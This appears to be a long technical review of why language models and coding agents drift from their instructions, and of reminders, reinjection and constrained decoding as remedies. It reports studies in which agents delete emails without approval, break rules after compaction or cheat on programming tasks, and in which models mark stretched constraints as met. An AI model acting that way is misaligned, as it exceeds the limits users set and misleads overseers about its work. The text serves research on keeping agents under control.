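# Reminders, reinserted constraints and constrained decoding during language-model generation

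## How a model generates text, and where an instruction can be asserted again

A language model is a neural network that computes what is likely to come next in a given text. People direct it by writing instructions, usually at the start of the text, such as "answer in French", "cite a source for each claim" or "do not delete files". The model may follow an instruction for a while, then stop as its own output and other material accumulate. This growing departure from the instruction is usually called *drift*.

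To counter drift, developers use techniques that assert the instruction again while the model is running. Most add text. A *reminder* is text added during a run to restate an instruction the model already has, or to point back to it. *Reinjection* is a reminder that repeats the full original instruction word for word. Other techniques instead change the network's internal numbers or restrict which words it can output next.

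A coding agent is a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands for a programmer. For example, a developer might start one with the rule "run the tests after every edit and never touch the config folder", and a user might then ask it to fix a login bug. The first part of the rule requires an action whenever a certain event occurs, while the second forbids an action for the whole task.

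### From context to the next token

Before a model reads text, software splits it into *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word, and replaces each token with an integer that points to an entry in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, has 201,088 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The *context* is all the text the model reads when it produces the next token, including the text it has already generated.

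Given a context $x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}$, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, $P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) expresses the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

Each step has an inside, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out. The network's layers turn the context into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. A last layer converts $h$ into one score per vocabulary entry, $z = W_o h + b$, and a function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

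$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how sharply the probabilities favour the top scores. A program then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by $p$, and appends it to the context. This process repeats with the longer context until the model produces a stop token or the output reaches a length limit.

In this loop, the developer's rule affects the output only because its tokens, near the top of the context, enter into the computation of $h$. Suppose the coding agent has just saved a change and its output so far reads "Next I will". The model gives some probability to "run the tests" and some to "open the next file", and the rule can shift these probabilities only through that computation. The shift can be large, because training has made models respond strongly to text that looks like an instruction. But the model has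 no separate record of instructions, so an instruction given once is present only as part of the text in the context.

### Roles and the system prompt

To help chat models tell instructions from other text, each message has a *role*, which labels its source as system, developer, user, assistant (the model itself) or tool. The *system prompt* is the developer's set of instructions at the start of the context. OpenAI reserves the system role for its own messages and gives application builders the developer role, while other companies put the developer's instructions under "system".

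The labels are themselves tokens. OpenAI's package page for harmony, the chat format of gpt-oss, shows a complete input. It contains, in order, a system message that gives the current date, a developer message telling the model always to respond in riddles, and a user's question about the weather in San Francisco, and it ends right after a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model receives all of this as one continuous string, with special tokens where one speaker stops and the next begins.

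Labels affect which instructions a model follows because developers train models to respect them. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to prioritize conflicting instructions in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) adds that a later message overrides a conflicting earlier one at the same level, and that assistant and tool messages have no authority of their own. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully match this description. Under these rules, a user who writes "skip the tests this time" overrides their own earlier instruction to run tests, but not a developer's.

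A message's role label doesn't prove who wrote it, because whoever assembles the context can put text under any role. Reminders depend on this. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) captured the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. Gemini CLI and Qwen Code both put their own text under the user role, and sometimes insert an assistant message that the model never wrote, thanking the user for the context.

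In the same captures, the first request from a recent Claude Code release was 74,078 characters long. The system prompt made up 13% of it, descriptions of the available tools made up most of the rest, and the user's sentence made up 0.03%. The rule about tests and the config folder is 64 characters long, so it would make up less than 0.1% of such a request, before the agent had opened any files.

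### The reasoning trace and the agent loop

Many current models are reasoning models, which write a *reasoning trace* for themselves before they answer. They generate the trace token by token, like any other text, and it becomes part of the context and influences the answer that follows. The trace may not stay in the context, however. The gpt-oss models write their traces in a separate "analysis" channel, and OpenAI tells developers to remove traces from past turns of a conversation. If the coding agent has written "I must run the tests after this edit" in its trace, that note can be gone by the user's next request.

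An agent also acts, by repeatedly calling tools and using the results to choose its next step. This cycle is the *agent loop*. The *harness* is the program around the model that assembles its context, runs its tools and can insert messages. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the context to the model, which returns either a message for the user, ending the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as reading a file. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the context and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

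The model keeps no working memory between calls, and the Codex harness resends the entire history each time. The rule about tests therefore reaches the model at every step, in its original place, but a growing amount of file contents, error messages and command output separates it from the point where the next token goes. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes nearly the same case from work on OpenDev, an open-source agent. An agent told to run tests after each edit does so for the first few turns but quietly stops some 20 tool calls later, even though the instruction is still in its system prompt.

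The rule can also disappear from the context. Every model has a *context window*, a maximum number of tokens for input and output combined. When a long task approaches that limit, the harness can use *compaction*, which replaces older context with a summary. A rule in the replaced part survives only if the summary includes it. Rules that a user gave in passing are therefore at greater risk than rules in a system prompt that the harness resends with each call.

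### Where the rule can come in again

Suppose the agent has made ten edits to fix the login bug and skipped the tests after the last two. Someone who wants it to follow the rule again can intervene in five places.

1. A new message can restate it. The user types the rule again, or the harness appends it automatically. A persistent reminder stays in the history from then on, and a transient reminder is there for one reply before the harness removes it. Bolin reports that Codex already handles changed permissions this way, by appending a fresh developer message in the same format as the original one and leaving the earlier text as it was.

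2. The reasoning trace can contain it. A prompt or special training can lead the model to write out the applicable rule before it decides anything, or a program can stop the trace partway, add a sentence such as "the rule says to run the tests first", and let the model continue from there. In form, the added sentence is then part of the model's own reasoning.

3. In an agent loop there is a gap between a tool result and the next model call. The model is idle, the harness is in control, and the harness knows what has just happened. It can therefore add "you edited a file, now run the tests" after an edit and stay silent after a file read. OpenDev places its reminders at this spot, so that they are the last thing in the context when the model resumes.

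4. The network's internal computation offers a way in that needs no words at all. Software can raise the weight that the rule's tokens have in the computation of $h$, or add a fixed quantity to the internal numbers that pushes the output in the wanted direction. Either method requires access to the inside of the network, which the developer of an application on someone else's closed model normally lacks.

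5. Last comes the choice of the token. After the model has computed its probabilities, a program can set those of all rule-breaking tokens to zero before it picks one, which is *constrained decoding*.

### Likelier compliance and impossible violations

Constrained decoding differs in kind from the other four because added text and internal steering can only make compliance more likely. The softmax formula uses exponentials, which are never zero, so a forbidden token keeps some positive probability however much a reminder or an internal adjustment lowers its score. Always picking the most probable token does not solve this, because in some contexts that may be the forbidden token.

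How much this matters depends on how often the agent faces the choice. If the agent has a 1% chance of skipping the tests after each edit, independently of its other edits, the chance of at least one skip over 100 edits is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. A reminder that cuts the rate tenfold, to 0.1%, lowers that chance to about 10%. This is good enough for tests, since the next run will probably catch whatever the skipped one would have caught, but a 10% chance of a breach may be far too high when the instruction is never to touch a certain folder.

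Constrained decoding can reduce the chance of a breach to exactly zero, but only if a program can check the rule token by token while the output is still incomplete. Such rules are typically grammars or patterns, such as a requirement that the output be valid JSON (a common data format) with certain fields. The config folder half of the rule can partly be checked this way. If the agent edits files through a tool that takes a file path, a grammar can exclude every path that begins with "config/", so the model cannot write such a call. But most coding agents can also run shell commands, and a command can reach the folder through a variable, a change of directory or a script that the agent wrote earlier. The guarantee covers only the text the model writes, not what that text does when a computer executes it.

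The half about tests is also awkward, because a grammar for a single tool call contains no record of the edit before it. The harness would have to track edits and, after each one, switch to a grammar that allows only the call that runs the tests. This is feasible and would work, but it would also force a test run between two edits that only make sense together, where a sensible programmer would wait.

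A reminder can express any rule that can be put into words, including rules that no grammar captures, such as "avoid risky changes" or "run the tests unless the edit only touched a comment". Internal steering falls between the two. It can express whatever an instruction expresses if it amplifies one already in the context, but a fixed push suits a general tendency, such as caution or brevity, better than a condition about one particular folder.

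Another way to get certainty is to control the action rather than the text. The harness can refuse to run a forbidden call, or the operating system can make the config folder read-only. In describing how OpenDev handles an agent stuck repeating the same tool call, Bui notes that a model can ignore injected text but cannot get past a halt in execution. For the config folder, a read-only permission is probably better than a grammar because it also blocks changes made through the shell, but it does not make the agent run the tests.

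### What to ask of each technique

The first of three questions to ask about each of these techniques is how much it improves compliance, compared with the same model doing the same task without it. A reminder to run tests adds little if the agent would have run them anyway.

Added text uses tokens, and its position affects how much the provider charges. Providers store the computation for the opening part of a context and reuse it at the next call, but Bolin explains that this works only if that part is identical down to the last token. Adding a reminder at the end keeps the stored computation valid. Rewriting the system prompt in the middle of a task invalidates nearly all of it, and deleting a temporary reminder invalidates the computation for everything after it. Reminders can also make answers less accurate or lead an agent to respond to the reminder instead of continuing its task.

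The effect of withdrawing an instruction is clearest in constrained decoding, which leaves the scores $z$ as the network computed them. If the harness lifts the constraint at some step, the forbidden token immediately has whatever probability the context gives it. That context differs somewhat from the one an unconstrained run would have produced, because it now contains compliant output, which also affects the model's next tokens. Only experiments can show whether a record of past compliance is enough to keep an agent running its tests after the reminders stop.

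## Why instructions lose their hold as output grows

A coding agent told to run its tests may do so for a few turns and then stop, often while the instruction is still in its system prompt. Researchers have suggested that the instruction may lose influence as the model spreads its attention over more text, that the model may copy its own earlier lapses, or that other requests may compete with the instruction. In some cases, compaction has removed the instruction. A reminder can restore a missing instruction, but it can only give more weight to one that is still there, which may not be enough.

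### Attention spread over more text

A network's *attention* mechanism sets how much each earlier token contributes when the model computes the next one. At position $t$ it gives every earlier token $i$ a weight $\alpha_{t,i}$, and the weights add up to 1. The share that goes to a rule is the sum over the rule's tokens:

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i \in \text{rule}} \alpha_{t,i}$$

If the model weighted all tokens equally, a 15-token rule would get 1.5% of the attention in a 1,000-token context and 0.015% in a 100,000-token context.

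The idea that this dilution causes drift goes back at least to Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each under its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". To test one copy at a given round, they replaced the other's message with a test question and scored the answer with code. Over the eight rounds, the tested copy complied less with its own prompt and gradually began to follow the other copy's.

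Li and colleagues also tracked $\pi(t)$ in a smaller model. It stayed roughly flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next, which is not the pattern equal weighting predicts. They noted that this showed only that drift and falling attention occur together.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) tested whether dilution causes the decline in the prompt's influence on later text by adding a bias towards the prompt to compensate. The bias removed or reversed the decline. This is good evidence that dilution is one cause, though attention weights alone are a misleading measure of influence, according to the same paper.

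Dilution is a weaker explanation for a result in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026), which covers 4,416 scripted debugging conversations with 12 models. At turn 2, the model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Some required something in every reply, such as an incident number, and others forbade something, such as bullet points. In Mistral Large 3, compliance with the bullet-point ban fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while the incident number appeared in every reply. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any point in the conversations.

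Gamage attributes the failures to dilution, and the number of tokens in the context predicted them, while the number of turns did not. But Gamage did not measure attention, and both rules came from the same file, so they were about equally far back and distance alone would not explain a difference between them. Another possible explanation is that the model copies its earlier replies. Each reply that obeys a requirement gives the model an example to copy. Obeying a prohibition on bulleted lists gives it no such example, and breaking the prohibition gives it a list to copy. If the same holds for the coding agent, it is more likely to break "never touch the config folder" than "run the tests after every edit".

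### The model's own earlier output

Training teaches a model to continue a text in a way that fits what came before, including its own mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with simple arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave the model a list of words, each with a number. Every turn named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. They then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong.

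Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. With a fully correct history, models of over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100, so length alone hardly hurt them, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. These results concern arithmetic errors, and the evidence on whether models keep following rules is more mixed.

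In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents that had given an answer that broke a rule often changed it to a compliant one after a neutral request to double-check. GLM's violations persisted, however, and its compliant answers eroded. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) reports that even a correct decision can make a violation on a similar item more likely. For example, an agent that was right to edit one file might then edit a similar file that the rule protects.

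A model's earlier replies seem to have only a small average effect on its later ones. In 2,973 finished conversations, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the last reply again. Scores rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Padding the replacements to the original length made almost no difference, so the gain came from removing the replies' content. They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. Most replacements changed nothing, but 63.7% of the conversations had at least one reply whose removal improved the result, so a few bad replies probably cause most of the harm.

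### Competing requests and missing rules

A model can drift from its instructions even in a short context. *Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows a chatbot that is told to begin every reply with the letter "o" but does so once and stops at the next question. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that compliance drops as a model's other work gets more demanding, even when the instruction is prominent and stays in the same position.

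The task itself can compete with an instruction. Agents in *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) broke more rules when told to keep working until the job was complete. The harness also sent a further message whenever an agent stopped, but half of the added violations came before any such message. A judge found that agents had mistaken these messages for permission in only 4 of 91 violations. The goal of finishing alone was apparently enough to outweigh the rule.

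Compaction is different because it can delete the rule. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent deleted emails without approval in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 afterwards. The summary had dropped the rule in 28 of those 30. But compaction cannot explain every violation. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents that cheated on a programming task had started before the first compaction.

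### Rules that a model can recite and still break

Researchers can check whether a model has lost a rule by asking the model to restate it. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, tested seven models this way as they wrote research proposals from 38 briefs. Each brief set hard constraints, such as limits on resources. Over six turns, a scripted user pressed for improvements with requests like "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question could not influence the proposal.

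The restatements were 97.3% accurate, and most of the shortfall came from one model's answers, which ran out of space before they were complete. Human raters, however, found an outright violation in 7.7% of the proposals that models wrote in a single turn and in 36.6% of those they wrote under pressure.

Kruthof also counted the runs in which a model restated the constraints correctly but its proposal stretched or broke at least one. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, this "knows-but-violates" rate ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. The exact rates are therefore unreliable, but both judges agreed that pressure lowers compliance. Under the Opus judge, about nine in ten knows-but-violates cases involved stretched constraints rather than clear breaches. The models' final checklists marked as met 223 of the 229 listed constraints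 that the judge considered stretched or broken.

The brief was still in the context when the models restated it, so the test shows only that they could find and copy the constraints. But an agent with a rule in its system prompt also has that rule in its context. Having the models go back over the brief after turns 2 and 4 lowered the rate from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama-3.3-70B.

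*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) makes a case that models really do forget constraints. Four open-weight models worked on problems whose constraints built up over several turns, and a solver program checked their answers. After feedback had removed most contradictions, the remaining errors were overwhelmingly answers that were internally consistent but ignored an earlier commitment. Accuracy also fell steeply as conversations got longer. However, the solver checked only the answers, so the results don't show whether a model could still have recited the commitment it ignored.

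### Drift as an equilibrium

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift levels off as a conversation grows, rather than getting steadily worse as the points above suggest. They also argue that reminders lower the level at which it settles.

They measure drift by comparing two models' predictions. Let $q_t$ be the probabilities that the model under test gives to possible next tokens at turn $t$, and let $p_t$ be those of a reference model that stands in for ideal behaviour. The drift at turn $t$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

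$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y) \log \frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows when the tested model gives high probability to tokens that the reference gives low probability. Suppose the coding agent can only run the tests or skip them. If the reference gives these options 90% and 10% and the agent gives them 50% each, the divergence is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$.

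The drift then changes from turn to turn according to a recurrence:

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

Here $g_t$ is a systematic push that depends on the current drift, $\eta_t$ is random noise no larger than $\epsilon$, and $\delta_t$ is the correction from a reminder. To estimate the push, Dongre and colleagues fit a straight line to the observed changes, $D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$. The average change is zero at the equilibrium $D^* = -a/b$. If $b$ is negative, drift tends to fall when it is above this equilibrium and rise when it is below it.

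Suppose, for example, that $b = -0.5$ and $a = 10.2$, so that $D^* = 20.4$. If drift starts at 10, it rises to 15.2, 17.8 and then 19.1, halving its distance from 20.4 each turn. A constant correction of 1.4 per turn lowers $a$ to 8.8 and the equilibrium to $8.8/0.5 = 17.6$.

Unlike a constant correction, an occasional reminder wears off. A single correction of 1.4 lowers the drift from 20.4 to 19.0, but it then climbs to 19.7, 20.05 and back towards 20.4. For reminders every third turn to match the constant correction's average of 17.6, each correction must be 4.2. The drift then cycles through 15.6, 18.0 and 19.2, so most of the benefit is gone just before each reminder. A persistent reminder may do somewhat better because it can keep acting on later turns.

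### What the experiments found

Dongre and colleagues tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, LLaMA-3.1-70B and Qwen2-7B on two tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the reference. In the first, a model had to rewrite a passage over eight turns as exactly three bullet points, in a formal tone and within a word limit, while the user asked for things like a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. Reminders came at turns 3 and 6.

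The second task used tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations about shopping and flights. The tested model played the customer, with a goal and some restrictions. In one conversation, the customer gave a date of birth it was supposed to withhold. In this task, reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%, for example from 5.83 to 5.39 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. A judge model's scores for how well the customer kept to its goal and profile rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

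The fitted equilibria are on another scale:

| Model | Reminders | $a$ | $b$ | $D^*$ | $1+b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | no | 29.20 | −1.43 | 20.4 | −0.43 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | yes | 42.93 | −2.44 | 17.6 | −1.44 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | no | 15.51 | −1.05 | 14.8 | −0.05 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | yes | 15.82 | −1.01 | 15.7 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 1.74 | −0.96 | 1.8 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 0.74 | −1.25 | 0.6 | −0.25 |

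Divergence for LLaMA-3.1-8B fell from 20.4 to 17.6. This drop probably reflects the reminders at turns 3 and 6, because divergences of 15 to 20 match the rewriting task, not tau-bench. For LLaMA-3.1-70B, the fitted equilibrium rose with reminders.

### Problems with the equilibrium model

The slopes do not support the theory well. In the linear model, each turn multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $1+b$. For LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders, this factor is −1.44, so a distance of 1 becomes −1.44, then 2.07, then −2.99. The drift swings more and more widely around the equilibrium of 17.6 instead of settling there.

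Slopes near −1 are also weak evidence of a restoring force. If the divergence at each turn were an independent random draw around a fixed average, a lower value would usually follow a high one, and the fitted slope would be about −1, which is roughly what the fits for LLaMA-3.1-70B show. These fits are evidence against drift that accumulates without limit, but they don't show that anything pulls the model back. Each fit also seems to use only seven changes, the number in one eight-turn conversation, because all the reported rank correlations are multiples of 1/28, as they would be with seven data points.

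The published bound on the drift has an error. If $e_t$ is the distance between the drift at turn $t$ and its equilibrium, the bound is:

$$e_t \le \lambda^t e_0 + \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\,(\epsilon - \bar{\delta})$$

Here $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average correction. The first term on the right shrinks towards zero over time. If corrections exceed the noise, the second term is negative, and the inequality eventually requires a distance to be negative, which is impossible. With $\lambda = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\bar{\delta} = 1.4$, for example, the right-hand side approaches −0.8. Yet Dongre and colleagues say that reminders lower the equilibrium in this case. They present the bound as illustrative, and it is easy to repair for a constant correction by treating the correction as lowering $D^*$ itself, which leaves only the noise term $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$ around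 the new value.

The measurements are also limited to tested models from 2024, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters. Divergence from GPT-4.1 doesn't necessarily mean that a model has broken a rule, since it can phrase a compliant answer in its own way. The measure is also noisy. GPT-4.1's divergence from itself should be zero, and Dongre and colleagues put it below 0.05, but their fit gives it an equilibrium of 1.8.

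Even a real plateau in drift can mean that the instruction has no effect left to lose. In *DIAL* (2026), models were told once, in the first turn, to bring a certain concept into their replies. By turn 10 they scored between 0.14 and 0.20 for that concept, compared with 0.16 for a model without the instruction. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), which compares ways to restate a persona, also cites earlier work in which models eventually returned to their default style.

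Longer tests have found continued decline. In the 50-turn conversations of *SEQUOR* (2026), compliance fell over time even with only one constraint, and it fell by 27% on average when constraints were added or replaced at random points. Kruthof's turn-by-turn scores are consistent with both levelling off and continued drift. Under pressure, Gemini Flash-Lite's compliance dropped at turn 2 and then levelled off, while its proposals kept getting more complicated. Drift may well level off over eight turns and still worsen over fifty, so the equilibrium model at best describes short conversations.

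*Instruction Capacity* (2026), a review of this research, reports that replacing a constraint mid-conversation restores compliance to its initial level, but that compliance then declines faster than before. If restating a constraint has the same effect as replacing it, reminders would have to become more frequent as a conversation grows.

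## Repeating the instruction during a conversation

The most direct response to drift is to repeat the instruction. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can help. In one of their 103 scenarios, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox and to get approval before it deletes any email. After a long series of harmless exchanges, the user asks for another clean-up. One version of this later request repeats the approval rule, and the other leaves it only in the conversation history.

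GPT-5.5 completed its task but broke the rule in 12.4% of runs when the rule appeared only in a long history, and in 1.0% when the request repeated it. With a short history, the rate was 1.0% with or without the repetition, so repeating the rule eliminated the effect of the long history. Four other recent models broke the rule in 9% to 10% of runs without the repetition and in less than 3% with it. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, fell only from 25.0% to 17.5%.

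In this test, the user repeated the right rule at the right moment. Shen and colleagues report that earlier methods for improving instruction following gave little or no benefit in these scenarios unless someone supplied the applicable rule. A program that inserts reminders has to determine on its own what to write and when.

### Choices in designing a reminder

If the coding agent begins to skip its tests, the program around it can reinject the full rule or insert a short pointer such as "remember the rules in your system prompt". A pointer works only if the original rule is still in the context, and the model must still find the rule and apply it. Reinjection also works after compaction has deleted the rule. A one-sentence rule is about as long as a pointer, so the choice matters mainly for long policies and character descriptions.

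Reminders can follow a fixed schedule, such as one every ten replies, which requires no measurement. A monitor can instead trigger a reminder when it detects drift, though by then some drift has happened. In an agent loop, an event such as a file edit can also trigger one. Shen and colleagues trigger reminders when a new task arrives. In their method, a language model stores each of the user's rules with its scope and the operations it covers, then adds the matching rules to later requests. Combined with a program that checked each action before it ran, this method reduced GPT-5.5's unsafe completions to zero. That result doesn't show how much the restored rules would achieve without the checks.

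Copies of a persistent reminder accumulate and take up tokens, while a transient reminder is removed and only the reply it influenced remains. The text can be generic or describe the model's mistake, as in "You skipped the tests after your last two edits. Run them now." To write the specific version, the program needs information about what went wrong.

### Six conditions compared

*Prompting Against Persona Drift*, a study by Leins, Haase and colleagues of models playing a character, includes most of these choices. The system prompt told a model to play a student who has symptoms of ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) often or, in a milder version, sometimes. The student then told a friend, played by another model, about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 from each side.

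After every four turns, four judge models rated the student's latest messages on 18 items from a clinical questionnaire for observers. They scored each item from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 54. The judges did not see the student's instructions, and their ratings agreed closely. A falling score indicates drift, meaning that the student displays fewer symptoms than at the start.

Leins and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. They ran 1,200 conversations, 25 for each combination of model, condition and version of the student, with six conditions and two versions. One condition had no reminders. In four others, the program inserted either the complete character description or a two-sentence pointer to it, either on a schedule or when the score had moved. In the sixth, a monitor model wrote a new instruction each time, aimed at the symptoms that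 had drifted.

Every reminder was a transient user message marked "System:". The scheduled reminders came after the second, fourth and sixth of the seven ratings (checkpoints).

| Condition | Reminders (median) | First score | Last score | Change per checkpoint | Reduction in decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 0 | 27.5 | 7.6 | −2.39 | – |
| Pointer, scheduled | 3 | 26.9 | 10.9 | −1.86 | 22% |
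| Pointer, triggered | 5 | 26.6 | 10.6 | −1.74 | 27% |
| Reinjection, scheduled | 3 | 26.3 | 13.2 | −1.56 | 35% |
| Reinjection, triggered | 4 | 26.2 | 12.9 | −1.47 | 38% |
| Behaviour-specific, triggered | 3 | 26.6 | 18.9 | −0.32 | 87% |

The last two columns start at checkpoint 2, because no reminder could act earlier, so they make the outcome look better than it was. Even with reinjection, the score fell by half over the conversation. With behaviour-specific instructions it fell by 7.7 points, of which the later rate of decline accounts for only $5 \times 0.32 = 1.6$. About 6 points were lost before the first reminder, so starting reminders earlier might have helped more than improving their text.

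Reinjection slowed the decline by 0.28 points per checkpoint more than the pointer did. This difference was statistically significant in the combined data, but not for either version of the student separately. For the student with milder symptoms, the pointer was not clearly better than no reminder. Leins and colleagues suggest that a generic pointer may be enough to restore a striking character but too vague for a subtle one, but they did not test this directly.

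A simulated student is also only roughly comparable to a model that has to obey a rule. A model either leaves the config folder alone or doesn't, whereas the number of symptoms a student shows in four messages depends partly on the topic. Some of the decline may have occurred because the conversation moved on to calmer subjects. The same four models played the students and judged them, and the experiment compared each student with its own first score rather than with an independent standard. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how reminders compare with one another than about how often they would prevent a model from breaking a rule.

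### Schedules and triggers

In the triggered conditions, the program inserted a reminder whenever the score differed from its first value by about 4.3 points or more, which could limit reminders to the conversations that needed them. The score declined only 0.11 points per checkpoint more slowly with triggered reminders than with scheduled ones, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 points faster to 0.29 points slower.

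The trigger also did not reduce the number of reminders. The score had already fallen by more than 4.3 points on average at checkpoint 2, so the trigger fired on most of its five opportunities. In practice, the experiment compared three scheduled reminders with four or five nearly continuous ones. It provides little evidence about a trigger that fires rarely and early.

*ERGO* (2025) found that resets triggered by the model's own uncertainty worked better than resets at fixed or random times. It measured uncertainty as the entropy of the next-token probabilities, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. After a reset, the model continued from a rewritten version of the conversation. On a tool-calling task, the triggered resets raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 12.5 percentage points. Resets at fixed intervals raised it by 8.5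 points and random resets by 4.5, although both methods used more resets.

On a database task, the gains were 40.0 points for triggered resets and 26.1 for fixed ones, but the triggered method used 96 resets and the fixed method 44, so frequency may explain part of the difference. A reset is also a stronger measure than a reminder because it removes the model's earlier mistakes from the context. Still, the tool-calling result shows that timing can matter if the signal identifies when the model is confused, which a threshold crossed in almost every conversation does not do.

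### How quickly a reminder wears off

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* alternated intervals with and without a reminder, and the scores followed a saw-tooth pattern. With reinjection, the mean score rose by 0.82 points across intervals with a reminder and fell by 5.19 across those without one. With the pointer, it fell by 0.55 and 4.77 points, respectively.

These figures overstate the contrast because the intervals without a reminder include the first, in which the score was dropping steeply anyway. A follow-up experiment gives a fairer comparison, with 400 further conversations that had a reminder after every checkpoint from the second to the sixth. At checkpoint 6, where the original schedule had left a gap, the denser schedule scored 4.59 points higher with reinjection and 3.43 higher with the pointer. At checkpoint 7, where both schedules had just supplied a reminder, the differences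 were only 0.33 and 1.25.

The two extra reminders thus had almost no effect by the end. A transient reminder seems to raise ratings by 4 or 5 points for the next few messages and then stop working, while the level they reach after a reminder slowly falls. Scheduled reinjection finished 5.6 points above the condition without reminders, but this is not much more than the effect of one reminder, and the final checkpoint came right after one. If the last rating had fallen between reminders, most of the advantage might have disappeared.

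The equilibrium model of Dongre and colleagues also predicts that the effect of an occasional reminder wears off, but in their model drift returns to a fixed level. Here, the scores were still falling after 28 turns.

Much of the fading probably occurred because the reminder was temporary. Each rating covered two of the student's replies, and the reminder was in the context for only one. Repeating an instruction in every message and leaving the copies in the context seems to work better. In *DIAL*'s ten-turn test, the effect of an instruction given only once faded over the conversation. When every user message repeated the instruction, the models still scored 1.27 for the concept at turn 10.

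That test does not show how long a single persistent reminder lasts, but Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this in *ContextEcho*, using 57 real sessions, mostly of programming. They copied the context at various points and asked the model questions such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Models often reply that they have no preferences in a fresh conversation, but many name a favourite after a long session.

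To reverse this change, they inserted one scripted exchange of about 78 tokens, which reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and showed a reply consisting of a single command. Claude Sonnet 5's answers were scored from 0 to 3 for how well they fitted the usual assistant manner, and they averaged 2.91 with the exchange and 1.54 without it. The score was still near the maximum about 100 messages later, and repeating the exchange every 30 messages made no visible difference.

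The comparison with the simulated students is suggestive, because here the reminder stayed in the context. But the task was also much easier, since the reminder practically contained the answer to the test questions and the intervening messages did not prompt the model to express preferences. Part of the effect was also not due to the reminder's content. An unrelated exchange of the same shape, about converting kilometres to metres, raised the score to 2.00, so any short, structured interruption seems to move the model towards its usual manner.

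Ding and colleagues also restated the session's original goal, but the effect of restating it faded towards the level without any insertion. The test questions concerned the model's preferences, which a programming goal doesn't specify, so the fading doesn't mean that the model forgot the goal.

Placement made a smaller difference. Four Claude models scored between 2.77 and 3.00 with the reminder exchange in a recent user turn, and between 2.50 and 2.85 with the same identity text in the system prompt. This fits the inbox experiment, in which a rule worked better in the latest request than further back.

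### Correcting the particular lapse

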